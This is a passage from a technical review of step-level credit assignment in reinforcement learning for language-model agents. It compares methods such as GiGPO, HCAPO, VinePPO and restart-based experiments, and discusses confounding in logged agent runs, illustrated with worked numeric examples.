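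A group of several visits is also uninformative if every visit ends with the same score, because all the step credits are then zero. Fan and Liu counted both cases and found no usable comparison for 33.7% of steps in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld. Even if scores differ, the agent may have taken the same action each time, so the group can't show whether another action would have been better.

Whole-run credit doesn't depend on repeat visits, so it still works at steps whose state occurs only once. GiGPO keeps this credit and becomes plain GRPO if no state recurs. A developer could also create the missing comparisons by restarting runs from such a state, but Feng and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much computation.

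Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, gives a transition credit, V(s′) − V(s), to some of the steps that otherwise have no credit. V(s) is the average discounted outcome of the runs that passed through state s. To estimate V for rarely visited states, ProGPO also uses outcomes from states that the model represents similarly. After this addition, 22.3% of WebShop steps and 33.1% of ALFWorld steps still had no credit. ProGPO reached a 71.5% success rate on WebShop and 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 67.6% and 85.5% for GiGPO.

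In the skill-and-luck decomposition, V(s′) − V(s) is the action's advantage plus the luck of the transition. Fan and Liu themselves warn against interpreting transition credit as a causal effect, because it can reflect randomness in the environment.

### Luck in the step credits

GiGPO's credits also partly reflect luck, because each visit's score depends on everything that happens afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe two WebShop runs in which the agent made the same correct click on the same page. One run finished in 8 steps, while the other took 23 because the agent kept browsing. GiGPO gave the click a total credit of +3.33 in the first run and −1.51 in the second. In the pot task, cleaning the pot did not help cool it, but the cleaning step received +4.13 in the one run of four that went on to succeed.

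These errors would largely average out over many runs, but they make training noisier. AdaStep therefore multiplies each group's step credits by the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between actions:

w(s) = variance of the actions' expected scores / total variance of scores

The weight w is 1 if the choice of action determines the outcome and 0 if only luck does. With this weight, the credits for the correct click became +1.07 and +0.35.

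The weight minimizes the squared error of each group's credits as estimates of the true advantages, which isn't quite the goal of training. In the coding example, the debugger decision after a crash has a weight of 0.0016/0.2356, or about 0.7%, so its step credit would almost vanish even though the debugger raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The weight reduces both signal and noise, so its benefit is that noisy states contribute less to the combined update.

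The weight is also hard to estimate from small groups. Wang and colleagues calculate it only if a group has at least two different actions with at least two scores each, and otherwise use the full step credit. AdaStep's success rates were 0.5 to 9.4 points higher than GiGPO's across three models and three benchmarks.

### Credit from hindsight

Hindsight credit instead compares an action's probability when the agent chose it with its probability given that the run succeeded. In the coding example, the agent uses the debugger after 80% of crashes. Of the 152 runs that crashed but still succeeded, the agent used the debugger in 128, or 84.2%, so the hindsight ratio is 0.842/0.8 = 1.05.

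By Bayes' rule, this equals the success rate after the action divided by the success rate before it:

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

For the debugger, the right-hand side is 0.40/0.38, which is also 1.05. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and multiplying by the earlier success rate, 0.38, gives the advantage, 0.02. Luck after the action doesn't affect the exact ratio, because it averages over everything that could follow, but the ratio is hard to estimate.

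#### GraphHCA

Zhu and colleagues simplify the ratio by assuming that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the chance of success depends only on the current state, not on the history or the time. Then P(success | s, a) equals the success rate Φ(s′) of the next state, and the credit for a step is log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s).

To estimate Φ, GraphHCA merges all runs of a task into one graph with a single node per state. Success has the value 1 and failure 0. Every other node gets 0.95 times the average value of the states that followed it, weighted by how often the agent went to each. A useful action in a failed run can therefore get positive credit if other runs succeeded from the state it reached. GraphHCA then standardizes the credits of actions taken in the same state and adds whole-run credit. Here too, actions taken in states visited only once get no step credit.

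If transitions are random, the credit mixes the action's effect with luck. Reading the code first raises the coding agent's expected success rate from 0.644 to 0.732, so its log ratio should be +0.13. But if the program then crashes, the credit is log(0.38/0.644) = −0.53, and if it runs, the credit is +0.24. Editing immediately gets the same two values, because the credit for a single step reflects only where the run landed.

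Reading still scores higher on average in this example, +0.09 against −0.22, because it leads to fewer crashes. But averaging can rank actions wrongly, because the logarithm penalizes risk. Suppose one plan leads half the time to a state with a 90% success rate and half the time to one with 10%, while another always leads to a state with 40%. The first plan succeeds more often, 50% of the time against 40%. But its average log success rate is lower, −1.20 against −0.92, so GraphHCA's step credit would be higher for the worse plan.

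Mismatched histories also do more damage here than in GiGPO, because the state's estimated value replaces the outcome instead of serving as a baseline. If the graph merges all visits to the sink, and every route to the stove passes through it, the sink has the same value whether or not the pot is cold. The step that cooled the pot then gets no advantage from what it made possible later, and only the whole-run credit still rewards it.

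GraphHCA nevertheless trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to succeed on 95.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.5% for GiGPO and 71.1% for GRPO. With the step credit alone, the success rate was 92.5%. On WebShop, GraphHCA reached 81.3%, the same as an earlier method that scores actions by the shortest observed path to success. Zhu and colleagues also trained a vision model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which every move has a fixed result. It solved 84.0% of puzzles, compared with 79.0% when trained with GiGPO. The assumption of fixed transitions is less likely to hold for an agent that works with live websites or with tests that sometimes fail at random.

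#### HCAPO

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model itself to estimate the ratio. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. This step takes about 8% of the training time because the model only scores existing text.

HCAPO divides this hindsight probability by its average over all steps in the run, rather than by the action's original probability. This can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the average is 0.8. A routine click with a probability of 0.95 both before and after the outcome is known has a true ratio of 1, but HCAPO's ratio is 1.19. An unusual action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a true ratio of 3, but HCAPO's ratio is 0.75.

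The method then multiplies the ratio by the run's discounted outcome, which counts the action's effect twice. Even with exact ratios and no discount, using the debugger after a crash would score 0.4 × 0.40/0.38 = 0.42 on average, and skipping it would score 0.3 × 0.30/0.38 = 0.24. The gap of 0.18 is almost double the true effect of 0.10. The score also still depends on luck, because the outcome comes from a single run. If that run fails, every action in it scores zero, however useful it was.

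HCAPO standardizes these scores across states, adds them to whole-run credit, and sets negative hindsight credits to zero in successful runs. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks. Tan and colleagues compare these results with GiGPO's published 90.8% and 72.8%, but the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the spread had reached 75.2% on WebShop. HCAPO shortened WebShop runs from about 7.8 steps with GRPO to 5.8. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the credits depend on the model's reasoning ability, and that prompts containing the outcome differ from those the agent normally sees.

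## Experiments that restart a run partway through

GiGPO and its successors can compare actions only where several runs happen to reach the same state. A developer can also create the comparison by restoring a saved state, making the agent take a different action and letting the run finish, whereas researchers can't return a patient to an earlier visit, even in a SMART.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) studies whether an agent in difficulty should try a recovery step. It splits a run in two at a saved state, and only one branch attempts the recovery. Because the replay is deterministic, the experiment shows both potential outcomes of the same case, so it can count rescues, where recovery turns failure into success, and harms, where it does the reverse. A randomized trial measures only the difference between the rescue rate and the harm rate.

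Most agents choose their actions at random, so a developer has to average over many continuations.

### What a restored state identifies

Zhang proves that the average difference between paired branches is an unbiased estimate of an action's effect under four conditions:

- The analyst samples the states and original actions from the population of interest.
- Both branches start from the same effective state. This includes hidden parts of the environment as well as the text the agent has read.
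- Both actions are possible in that state and have a consistent meaning.
- The branches share the same continuation policy, turn limit, scoring and procedure for drawing random numbers.

The estimate is the mean outcome after the original action minus the mean outcome after a reference action, which the analyst draws from a stated distribution. If that distribution always gives the same action, the result is a blip under the chosen continuation policy. If the distribution is the agent's own policy, and the same policy finishes the run, the result is the advantage. The analyst doesn't need to assume exchangeability, as they would with logged runs, because no hidden cause can influence which branch gets which action.

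Restarting is especially useful for decisions that ordinary runs rarely test. In the coding example, only 40% of runs crash, and the agent skips the debugger in only a fifth of those. A developer would need about 1,350 full runs for the estimated effect of using the debugger after a crash to be two standard errors from zero. Restarting from the crashed state and forcing each option half the time would take only about 360 continuations. The saving is larger when the agent almost always makes the same choice. If it picks an option 1% of the time, forcing each option half the time reduces the number of runs needed through that history by a factor of about 25.

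Measuring an alternative action's effect requires fresh continuations from the original action too. Suppose a run failed, but would succeed 20% of the time if the agent repeated the same action and carried on. If an alternative succeeds 70% of the time, its effect is 50 points, but comparing it with the recorded failure would give 70. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore replays the original action as a placebo and subtracts its success rate from the alternative's. It uses five continuations for each action, so the standard error of the estimated effect in this example would be about 27 points.

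Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce this noise without changing the average. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares a simulated fire with and without one agent's firefighting. The agent's credit was negative in 47% of 65,536 samples when the two branches used independent random numbers for the fire, and never negative when they shared them. A language-model agent may benefit less, because the same random numbers can produce unrelated actions once the two branches have different histories.

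### How VinePPO works

VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues first posted in 2024, uses restarts to train models on mathematics problems. The problem and the solution so far make up the whole visible state, so the software can restart by feeding that text back to the model. The procedure is:

1. The model writes a complete solution, and a program checks the answer.
2. The software cuts the solution off at an intermediate point.
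3. The model completes the partial solution K times.
4. The share of correct completions is the estimated value of that point.
5. The training algorithm uses these values to calculate credit, in place of a critic's predictions.

Zhang calculates the credit as the final outcome minus the value before the step. It can also be calculated as the value after the step minus the value before it. If two of four completions succeed from before a step and three of four from after it, the step's credit is 0.25. This removes most of the luck in the original run's ending, but adds the error of a second estimate. For the debugger after a crash, whose true advantage is 0.02, the standard deviation of a single credit would be 0.55 with the first formula and 0.34 with the second if K is 4, so individual credits are still mostly noise.

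According to Zhang, VinePPO outperformed the PPO baselines in the same study on GSM8K (school math problems) and MATH (competition problems). It requires K extra completions at every restart point.

### The cost for a 50-turn agent

Suppose an agent's runs always last 50 turns, and a developer restarts one run four times from the state before each turn. A continuation from the first turn takes 50 turns, one from the second takes 49, and so on. Restarting once from every turn therefore takes 1,275 turns, and restarting four times takes 5,100. Including the original run, the total is 5,150 turns, or 103 full runs. Zhang cites a coding setup that averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. At that number of tokens per turn, assigning credit in a single 50-turn run would take about 10.5 million tokens.

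The same budget would reduce the variance of an average policy update more if the developer spent it on full runs. When the success rate is near one half, whole-run credit has a variance of about 0.25. The difference between two values, each estimated from four continuations, has a variance of about 0.125. Restarts would halve the variance of the update from one run, while spending the budget on 103 independent runs would divide it by 103. Full runs are about 50 times as efficient by this measure. Using more continuations doesn't help, because the computation required rises about as fast as the variance falls.

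This calculation is somewhat biased against restarts. It counts only the turns the agent generates, but a developer also has to compute an update for every full run and not for continuations that only estimate values. It also assumes that the developer trains on none of the continuations. Still, it suggests that restarting at every turn is a poor use of a limited budget, even though restarting is a good way to measure a particular decision.

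*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimated that valuing every action in its recordings of agents that repair computer networks would take 114,520 resumed episodes and about 6,000 GPU-hours. The paper instead reports a smaller experiment with 544 continuations, four from each state. The 19 actions that a rule-based measure rated most harmful all got zero credit, because the outcome was already almost settled by then. If the agent is going to fail anyway, further damage to the network doesn't change its success rate.

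### Branching at fewer points

Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, also think sampling from every step takes too much computation, and train only on steps they have verified as critical. Tree-based methods save computation by letting several runs share their opening turns. One is Tree-GRPO, which *TreeHCA* (2026) describes as comparing branches both within a tree and between trees. Eight separate 50-turn runs take 400 turns, but four runs that each split in two after turn 25 produce eight endings in 300 turns, and the developer can train on all eight. However, there are only four independent openings, so the branched runs provide less evidence about early decisions than eight separate runs would.

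*Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) branches where the model is most uncertain about the next token, which is also where ordinary sampling is most informative. Enlarging the tree to 15 runs raised pass rates on three benchmarks, although each update still used only eight runs, chosen at random. The larger tree gave better estimates of credit but took more computation, so the result doesn't show that the extra branches were worth the added computation.

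More branching doesn't always help. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores to choose which branches to extend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The method did best when it scored the branches at intervals of 13 and extended two of them in two ways each. Extending four branches reduced the share of solved problems to 26.6%, and extending two branches in three ways each reduced it to 25.8%. But lengthening the interval from 13 to 15 reduced it to 23.4%. That is a surprisingly large drop for such a small change, so chance may explain part of these differences.

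Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *RTMC*, avoid restarts by matching states across eight ordinary runs to build a tree. Their method summarizes a coding agent's progress by the files viewed, edits made and test results, so two runs can match even if they did these things in a different order. An action's credit is the average discounted return after that action minus an estimate of the state's value. *Back to the Definition* argues that this is essentially GiGPO's estimator.

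| Training method | Problems solved, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| GRPO | 49.0% |
| GRPO with small step rewards | 50.4% |
| RTMC without smoothing | 49.7% |
| RTMC | 52.2% |

Most states occurred in only one run, where the basic formula gives zero credit, so RTMC smooths each state's value towards the group's success rate. A state visited once then gets two-thirds of the difference between the run's return and the group's success rate, which is close to whole-run credit. RTMC solved nine more of the 500 problems than GRPO plus step rewards, the fairest comparison because RTMC also uses step rewards. That difference could easily be due to chance.

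### Experiments with matched budgets

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with two restart methods, giving each about eight runs per problem. GRPO used eight full runs. The restart methods used four full runs and four continuations from a point in a failed solution. One picked that point at random, and the other asked the model to find its first mistake and restarted just before it. The researchers trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for a 14-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations over three seeds.

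| Benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random restart | Restart before the suspected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% (1.5) | 25.7% (0.9) | 25.5% (1.2) |
| Strategic reasoning | 71.4% | 69.5% (2.8) | 69.6% (3.9) | 74.9% (0.2) |
| Common sense | 65.8% | 66.1% (16.7) | 77.7% (2.3) | 80.6% (0.9) |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9% (6.8) | 39.8% (13.0) | 45.5% (11.8) |

Samanta and colleagues conclude that random restarts work about as well as GRPO and that restarts before the suspected mistake work better. These targeted restarts had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks with the 14-billion-parameter model and on six with a smaller one. But no method improved the larger model's score on olympiad problems, the kind used in training. The gains came from other subjects, where results varied greatly between seeds, so they are weak evidence that targeted restarts corrected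 particular mathematical errors.

The results are clearer for coding, where restarting before the suspected mistake reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO, and random restarts again matched GRPO. About half of the chosen restart points were at or before the mistake identified by a stronger model. From these points, four attempts produced a correct solution 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% from points after the mistake.

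Samanta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to choose restart points carefully. If only a share p of the states an agent reaches has an action clearly better than its usual behaviour, random restarts need about 1/p² times as many samples as restarts from those states alone. When p is 10%, that is 100 times as many. The comparison assumes a perfect way to recognize those states.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, tested restarts on agents that answer questions by searching, reading and checking documents. Their method, PCCC-RL, predicts the credit for every action and checks a random subset by restoring the tools and running both the chosen action and an alternative. If d is the prediction, D is the difference in outcome between the two branches and q is the probability of a check, the credit is:

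d + (D − d)/q if the method checks the action, and d otherwise.

Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the probability of a check is 0.25 and the measured difference is 1. The credit is 3.7 with a check and 0.1 without one, which averages to 1 when weighted by how often each occurs. As with centering in a micro-randomized trial, a poor prediction adds noise but no bias, because the developer knows the probability of a check. But the corrections become very large when checks are rare.

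The alternative must not depend on the action it is compared with. Suppose three actions succeed 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. If the software compares the first with the second and the second with the third, the first gets a credit of 0.1 and the second 0.4, so training would favour the second-best action. PCCC-RL selects the alternative using only the history.

Each method could generate up to 100 million tokens, including all continuations. The table shows how often the agent gave the right answer and cited all the supporting evidence, averaged over eight seeds.

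| Method | Use of the budget | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-RL | Full runs only | 51.8% | 31.0% | 50.4% |
| AM-CF | The same amount of restarting, used to train a step score | 52.5% | 33.0% | 50.4% |
| C3 | Alternative continuations from shared histories | 55.8% | 35.9% | 52.4% |
| PCCC-RL | Predicted credit, corrected by restarts | 56.7% | 36.8% | 52.2% |

Here restarts did better than extra full runs, by 4.9 points on HotpotQA and 5.8 on MuSiQue. This is consistent with the estimate for the 50-turn agent, because PCCC-RL restarts from only some decisions in much shorter runs. For the same amount of ordinary training, it generated about 1.9 times as many tokens as training on outcomes alone, rather than 103 times. Its predictor also applies what it learns from one restart to other decisions.

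PCCC-RL's advantage depends on the budget. When both methods used the same number of tokens, PCCC-RL used about 14% more computation than CM-RL. At the highest level of computation that Meng and colleagues could compare on MuSiQue, both C3 and a version that checked actions uniformly outperformed PCCC-RL. The gain from PCCC-RL's correction within a single update was too small to detect.

### What a restart fails to restore

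Feeding text back to a model doesn't exactly recreate its earlier computation. A model stores intermediate results as it writes, and recomputing them from the text can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The rounding then differs, which slightly changes the model's output probabilities.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how credit estimates change when a run is restarted by feeding its text back to the model instead of resuming the stored computation. It examined tokens where the model had been nearly undecided. The main test estimated each token's credit from four continuations with that token and four with the runner-up. Matteson made each estimate twice by resuming the stored computation and once by feeding the text back, using the same random seeds each time. Feeding the text back changed the sign of 33.8% of the estimates, counting changes to or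 from zero, while repeating the original procedure changed 15.1%. Across six setups, the difference between these two rates was 14 to 28 percentage points.

The discrepancy is unlikely to harm training much. The average shift in credit was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to 0.006), and credit rarely flipped between positive and negative. Sampling four continuations per option with fresh random seeds already gives a standard error of up to 0.35. The problem is more serious for researchers who want to identify the few tokens that decided an answer, since small changes can move a token across the cut-off. Software that always adds numbers in the same order eliminated the discrepancy.

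Restoring a coding agent's transcript does not restore its environment, which includes files, running processes and installed packages. *ReplayRCA* re-executes every recorded action and checks that each response matches the original exactly before it changes anything. This check can miss a difference in the environment that hasn't yet affected any response.

Some environments can't return to an earlier state. A website may have sold the last ticket, or a person may have read a message and other agents may have acted on it. Meng and colleagues note that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or a reproducible emulator. A developer can restart a simulated customer from the same point, but the experiment then measures the action's effect only on the simulated customer. For real customers, the developer has to rely on ordinary runs and the agent's recorded probabilities.

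### Deleting a step is a different experiment

Some methods delete a step and hold later actions fixed, which measures a direct effect. A restart measures the total effect, because the agent can respond to the change.

Deleting a step and replaying the rest of the run can hide the step's benefit. Suppose a coding agent reads the surrounding code, makes a good edit and passes the tests. If a developer deletes the reading step and repeats the same edit, the tests still pass. Reading raised the success rate by 17.6 percentage points because it made a good edit more likely, and the replay misses this benefit because it keeps the good edit. Comparing runs within each intermediate state hid the benefit for the same reason.

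*TrajEvolve* (2026) assigns credit in successful runs of household tasks by removing one step, replaying the remaining actions and labeling the step "necessary" if the task can no longer be completed. In one run, an agent has to put a clean knife on a side table. The agent first searches two unrelated drawers, and the method labels those searches redundant. Those labels are correct for the recorded actions, but the agent may have gone to the right place only because it had ruled out the drawers.

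Deletion can also exaggerate a step's importance. If a developer deletes the action of picking up a knife, the later recorded actions fail. A live agent might notice that its hands were empty and pick up the knife one turn later, so the total effect of the omission could be close to zero.

*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), by Meng and colleagues, assigns credit by running an alternative action, and edits the evidence only to test the trained agent. An earlier version, which called the method CVT-RL, included deletion among its interventions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion because it puts the agent in situations that its policy would not normally produce. It instead samples a new action from the same policy, and notes that a step with almost no direct effect can have a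 large total effect by changing a later choice.

In teams of agents, deleting one agent's message changes what the others read. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which introduced C3, shows that this shifts the credit of every possible message at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays correct, but comparisons between agents can be wrong.

Deletion can still measure a total effect if the agent is free to respond to the change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of ten search results, then lets the agent continue from that step. A document that doesn't contain the answer may still supply the name the agent needs for its next search. The paper found that a document's usefulness on its own did not predict its effect on the rest of the run.

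## Step scores learned from logged runs

Restarts measure the effect of a decision well but take too much compute to use at every step. Developers therefore often use labels they have already collected to train a process reward model, which scores the steps of new runs with very little compute. Whether a score reflects the step's effect depends on where the labels came from.

### Three sources of labels

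A step can be labeled by cutting the run off after it and generating continuations from that point, as in VinePPO. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rule that a step counts as correct if even one continuation reaches the right answer. This rule hides large effects. With eight continuations, a step that lowers the chance of success from 90% to 30% is still labeled "correct" 94% of the time.

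The labels also depend on which model finishes the run. When Yang and colleagues had two models label the steps of the same 1,000 mathematics solutions, the labels matched for only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise, but a step's effect also depends on the policy that continues the run. Labelling about a million steps this way took roughly 23,000 GPU-hours.

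Outcome regression takes fewer resources because it needs only finished runs. In one version, a model learns step scores that add up to the final outcome. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that this leaves the credit for each step ambiguous, because training constrains only the total. In another version, a model predicts the outcome from the run so far, and a step's credit is how much it changes the prediction.

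The third source is a language model that reads the run and judges each step. Yang and colleagues told their judge to mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. They then trained one scorer on the judge's labels and another on continuation-based labels for the same solutions. When picking one of 64 candidate answers, the judge-trained scorer chose correctly for 78.6% of problems and the continuation-trained scorer for 76.0%.

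That doesn't make judges better at assigning credit. If a model always notices and repairs a certain mistake, a judge should still mark the step as mathematically wrong, even though continuations should show that it makes no difference to the final answer. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that scorers often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. It attributes this partly to training data in which correct steps outnumber incorrect ones, even in solutions that fail.

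Only continuations involve intervention, and they intervene only on what happens after the cut. The original agent chose the step before the cut, possibly because the run was going badly. In the coding example, even exact continuation scores would be lower on average for steps that used the debugger, by the same misleading gap as in the raw comparison. To find a step's effect, a developer has to compare scores at the same history, either for two alternative actions or before and after the step.

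Outcome regression relies on associations between steps and outcomes, and a verdict from a judge depends on the judge's knowledge of such tasks. Zhang treats critics, step scorers and judges as proxies unless they have been calibrated against continuations or interventions.

### Helpful steps that predict failure

Agents tend to undo edits, re-check their work and ask for help when a task is going badly, so these steps, like using the debugger, can be associated with failure even when they help. Suppose a model predicts the outcome of the coding runs before and after each step. If it takes the crash into account, its prediction rises from 0.38 to 0.40 when the agent uses the debugger, and this increase of 0.02 is the correct credit. If it ignores the crash, its prediction falls from 0.64 to 0.54 at the same step.

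Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a similar reversal in 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 problems. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents take more steps on harder problems. When different agents were compared on the same problem, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones.

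The second comparison is confounded too, because the agents that solve a given problem tend to be the stronger ones. Each agent tried each problem only once, so the data can't show whether the same agent does better on a problem when it takes more steps. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing tended to solve more problems (correlation 0.50), but one agent solved 78% of the problems with almost no testing.

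Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 answers per question from each of ten reasoning models and compared answers from the same model to the same question. For most models, answers with a larger share of re-checking were still less accurate. This doesn't show that re-checking lowers accuracy, because a model that has already made a mistake has more to re-check.

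The researchers then tested one possible cause. They took 240 incorrect answers, cut each off after a line of reasoning that the model had abandoned, and had the model continue eight times with the abandoned reasoning in place and eight times without it. Removing it raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. Part of the association is therefore causal, because abandoned reasoning makes later reasoning worse. But the experiment did not measure any harm from the decision to turn back. It also probably overstates the harm of typical abandoned reasoning, because it used only answers that had failed.

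They also present as causal evidence the finding that choosing the answer with the smallest share of abandoned steps improved accuracy. But this could happen as long as abandoned steps predict failure, whether or not they cause it.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports that models that backtracked more in spatial puzzles were less accurate. Yet giving weaker models the option to backtrack raised their accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points, so for these models the effect was the opposite of what the association suggested. Stronger models lost 1.8 to 5.8 points when given the same option.

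Evidence from agents that use tools is less direct. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) studied web tasks that require backtracking. Failed runs were longer than successful ones for five of six agents, which the paper attributes to unsuccessful attempts to recover. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs, so a retry after an error does not in itself indicate failure. But if failed runs contain more errors, they would also contain more retries, and a score that ignores the errors would still associate retries with failure.

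Existing step scorers do worse on solutions that contain a corrected mistake. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions that all ended in the right answer, and measured how often each one classified a solution as correct.

| Step scorer | No mistakes along the way | Mistakes that the model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM | 79% | 27% |

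Yang and colleagues blame the usual training data, which stops at the first mistake in a failed solution and so contains few examples of recovery. This problem is different from confounding. None of these studies trained a step score on the outcomes of logged agent runs and then used restarts to check whether it penalized helpful recovery steps. The theory predicts that such a score would penalize them, and these results make that plausible.

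One way to avoid this problem is to predict the benefit of a recovery step separately from the signs of trouble. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* does this for agents whose latest observation may be outdated or missing, and which can ask the environment for a new one. One model estimates the probability that the observation is faulty, and two others estimate the chance of success with and without a new one. Those two were trained on paired branches, one with a new observation and one without, so their estimates are based on interventions. Using these predictions to decide when to ask raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more successes in 300 test runs.

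### Two worlds with the same log

Better prediction can't always fix a confounded score. In Zhang's counterexample, the same log is consistent with two opposite effects. To illustrate this, suppose a router sends each request to a small or a large model. Half of the requests are hard, and the router can tell which ones, but the log doesn't record their difficulty.

| Request | Router's choice | World 1, small model | World 1, large model | World 2, small model | World 2, large model |
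|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Hard | Large | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Compared with the small model, the large model raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in world 1 and lowers it by 50 points in world 2. Both worlds produce the same log because the router never makes a choice that would fail. A step score trained on this log would therefore be the same in both worlds, however many runs the log contained.

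Adding the difficulty to the log wouldn't be enough here, because the router always makes the same choice for a given difficulty. The router would also have to choose at random some of the time.

A milder version of the problem is common. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, warn that a larger model can look worse in logs because a router gives it harder requests. Suppose the small model succeeds on 30% of hard requests and 80% of easy ones, and the large model on 40% and 90%. If half of all requests are hard, and the router sends the large model 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones, and the small model the rest, then the logs show a 50% success rate for the large model and 70% for the small one.

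These failures occur only when the log omits something that influenced the choice and is also related to the outcome. For example, a human supervisor might step in after noticing a problem on a screen that the software doesn't record. Hidden reasoning can have the same effect if it stays in the agent's prompt, since an insight at turn 5 may influence both that turn's action and the quality of later work. If the software deletes the reasoning after each action, the reasoning can affect the outcome only through that action, so omitting it from the log doesn't confound the comparison.

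The counterexample doesn't apply when a model samples its actions from a recorded prompt with recorded probabilities. An analyst can reintroduce confounding by training a score on a summary of the prompt that omits the crash. G-estimation avoids this confounding if it uses action probabilities calculated from the full prompt.

### What a log must record

To apply g-estimation to agent runs, an analyst needs a log with:

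- the exact input to each decision, including any shortened outputs or notes that the software added
- the action, and a definition of the options under comparison
- the probability of each option under the settings that the agent actually used
- every choice by a router, a human or other software, with the information behind it and its probability
- the version of the model that continued the run, and any limit on turns or time
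- the final outcome of every run, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped

The action probabilities are the hardest part to obtain. A log can include the probability of the exact command an agent wrote, but an analyst usually wants to compare kinds of action, such as running the tests or not, and many different commands run the tests. A developer can estimate the probability of each kind by sampling the next action 100 times from the saved prompt. If the true probability is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Sampling takes much less compute than a restart because each sample is one action instead of a whole continuation.

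Zhang proposes that each paper on credit assignment include a card with similar information. The card would also record whether the evidence came from a real rerun, a comparison of logged runs or a model's prediction.

### Estimates from agent runs

Frauen and colleagues describe evaluating agents' sequential decisions from logs as an open problem. Earlier actions change the documents and tool outputs that influence later actions, and the difficulty of a request can confound the whole sequence. They call for methods that can handle this and stay reliable when the logs contain few examples of an alternative and each final outcome is expensive to obtain. They consider it unsettled whether the prompt and logged context are enough to remove confounding even for a single routing decision.

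They think correcting biased judges with a small set of trusted labels is more immediately promising. Suppose a judge approves 70% of 10,000 steps. In a random sample of 200 of those steps, it approves 72% while human experts approve 57%. Subtracting this 15-point difference from 70% gives a corrected rate of 55%. This corrects the average but doesn't show which individual steps the judge got wrong in the rest of the data.

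Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, avoided confounding by randomizing decisions within each run, which makes their study a micro-randomized trial with an agent in place of the patient. Whenever a customer-service agent proposed a tool call, a coin flip determined whether the call ran immediately or a stronger model reviewed it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

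Sawarni and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator for the effect of one review when later reviews stay random. The estimator starts from a predicted effect and corrects it with prediction errors, weighted using the known probability of review. They used g-estimation for the effect of one review with no further reviews. They divided the runs into four phases, such as before and after the agent had identified the customer, and fitted one effect model per phase instead of one for each of up to 28 decisions.

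They then checked g-estimation against direct experiments. They applied it to 2,280 randomized runs to estimate how much each of nine review rules would improve the success rate. One rule, for example, was to review every request for order details and nothing else. They also tested each rule directly in 456 new runs. Both methods found a gain for all nine rules, and the direct estimate fell within g-estimation's 95% interval for eight of them. The direct experiments took 4,104 runs for these nine rules alone, whereas g-estimation used the same 2,280 runs for all of them.

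In a second test, on a simulated phone, reviewing calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by 1.8 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one of these tools, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few intervals would probably exclude zero by chance. They recommend testing such findings in new trials.

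The g-estimates also depend on the blip formula, whose features the researchers chose by hand. The study measured the effect of an outside reviewer, not of the agent's own actions. The same equations would apply to the agent's actions if a training log recorded their probabilities, but none of the agent studies described here has tried this.

### Baseline, reward or explanation

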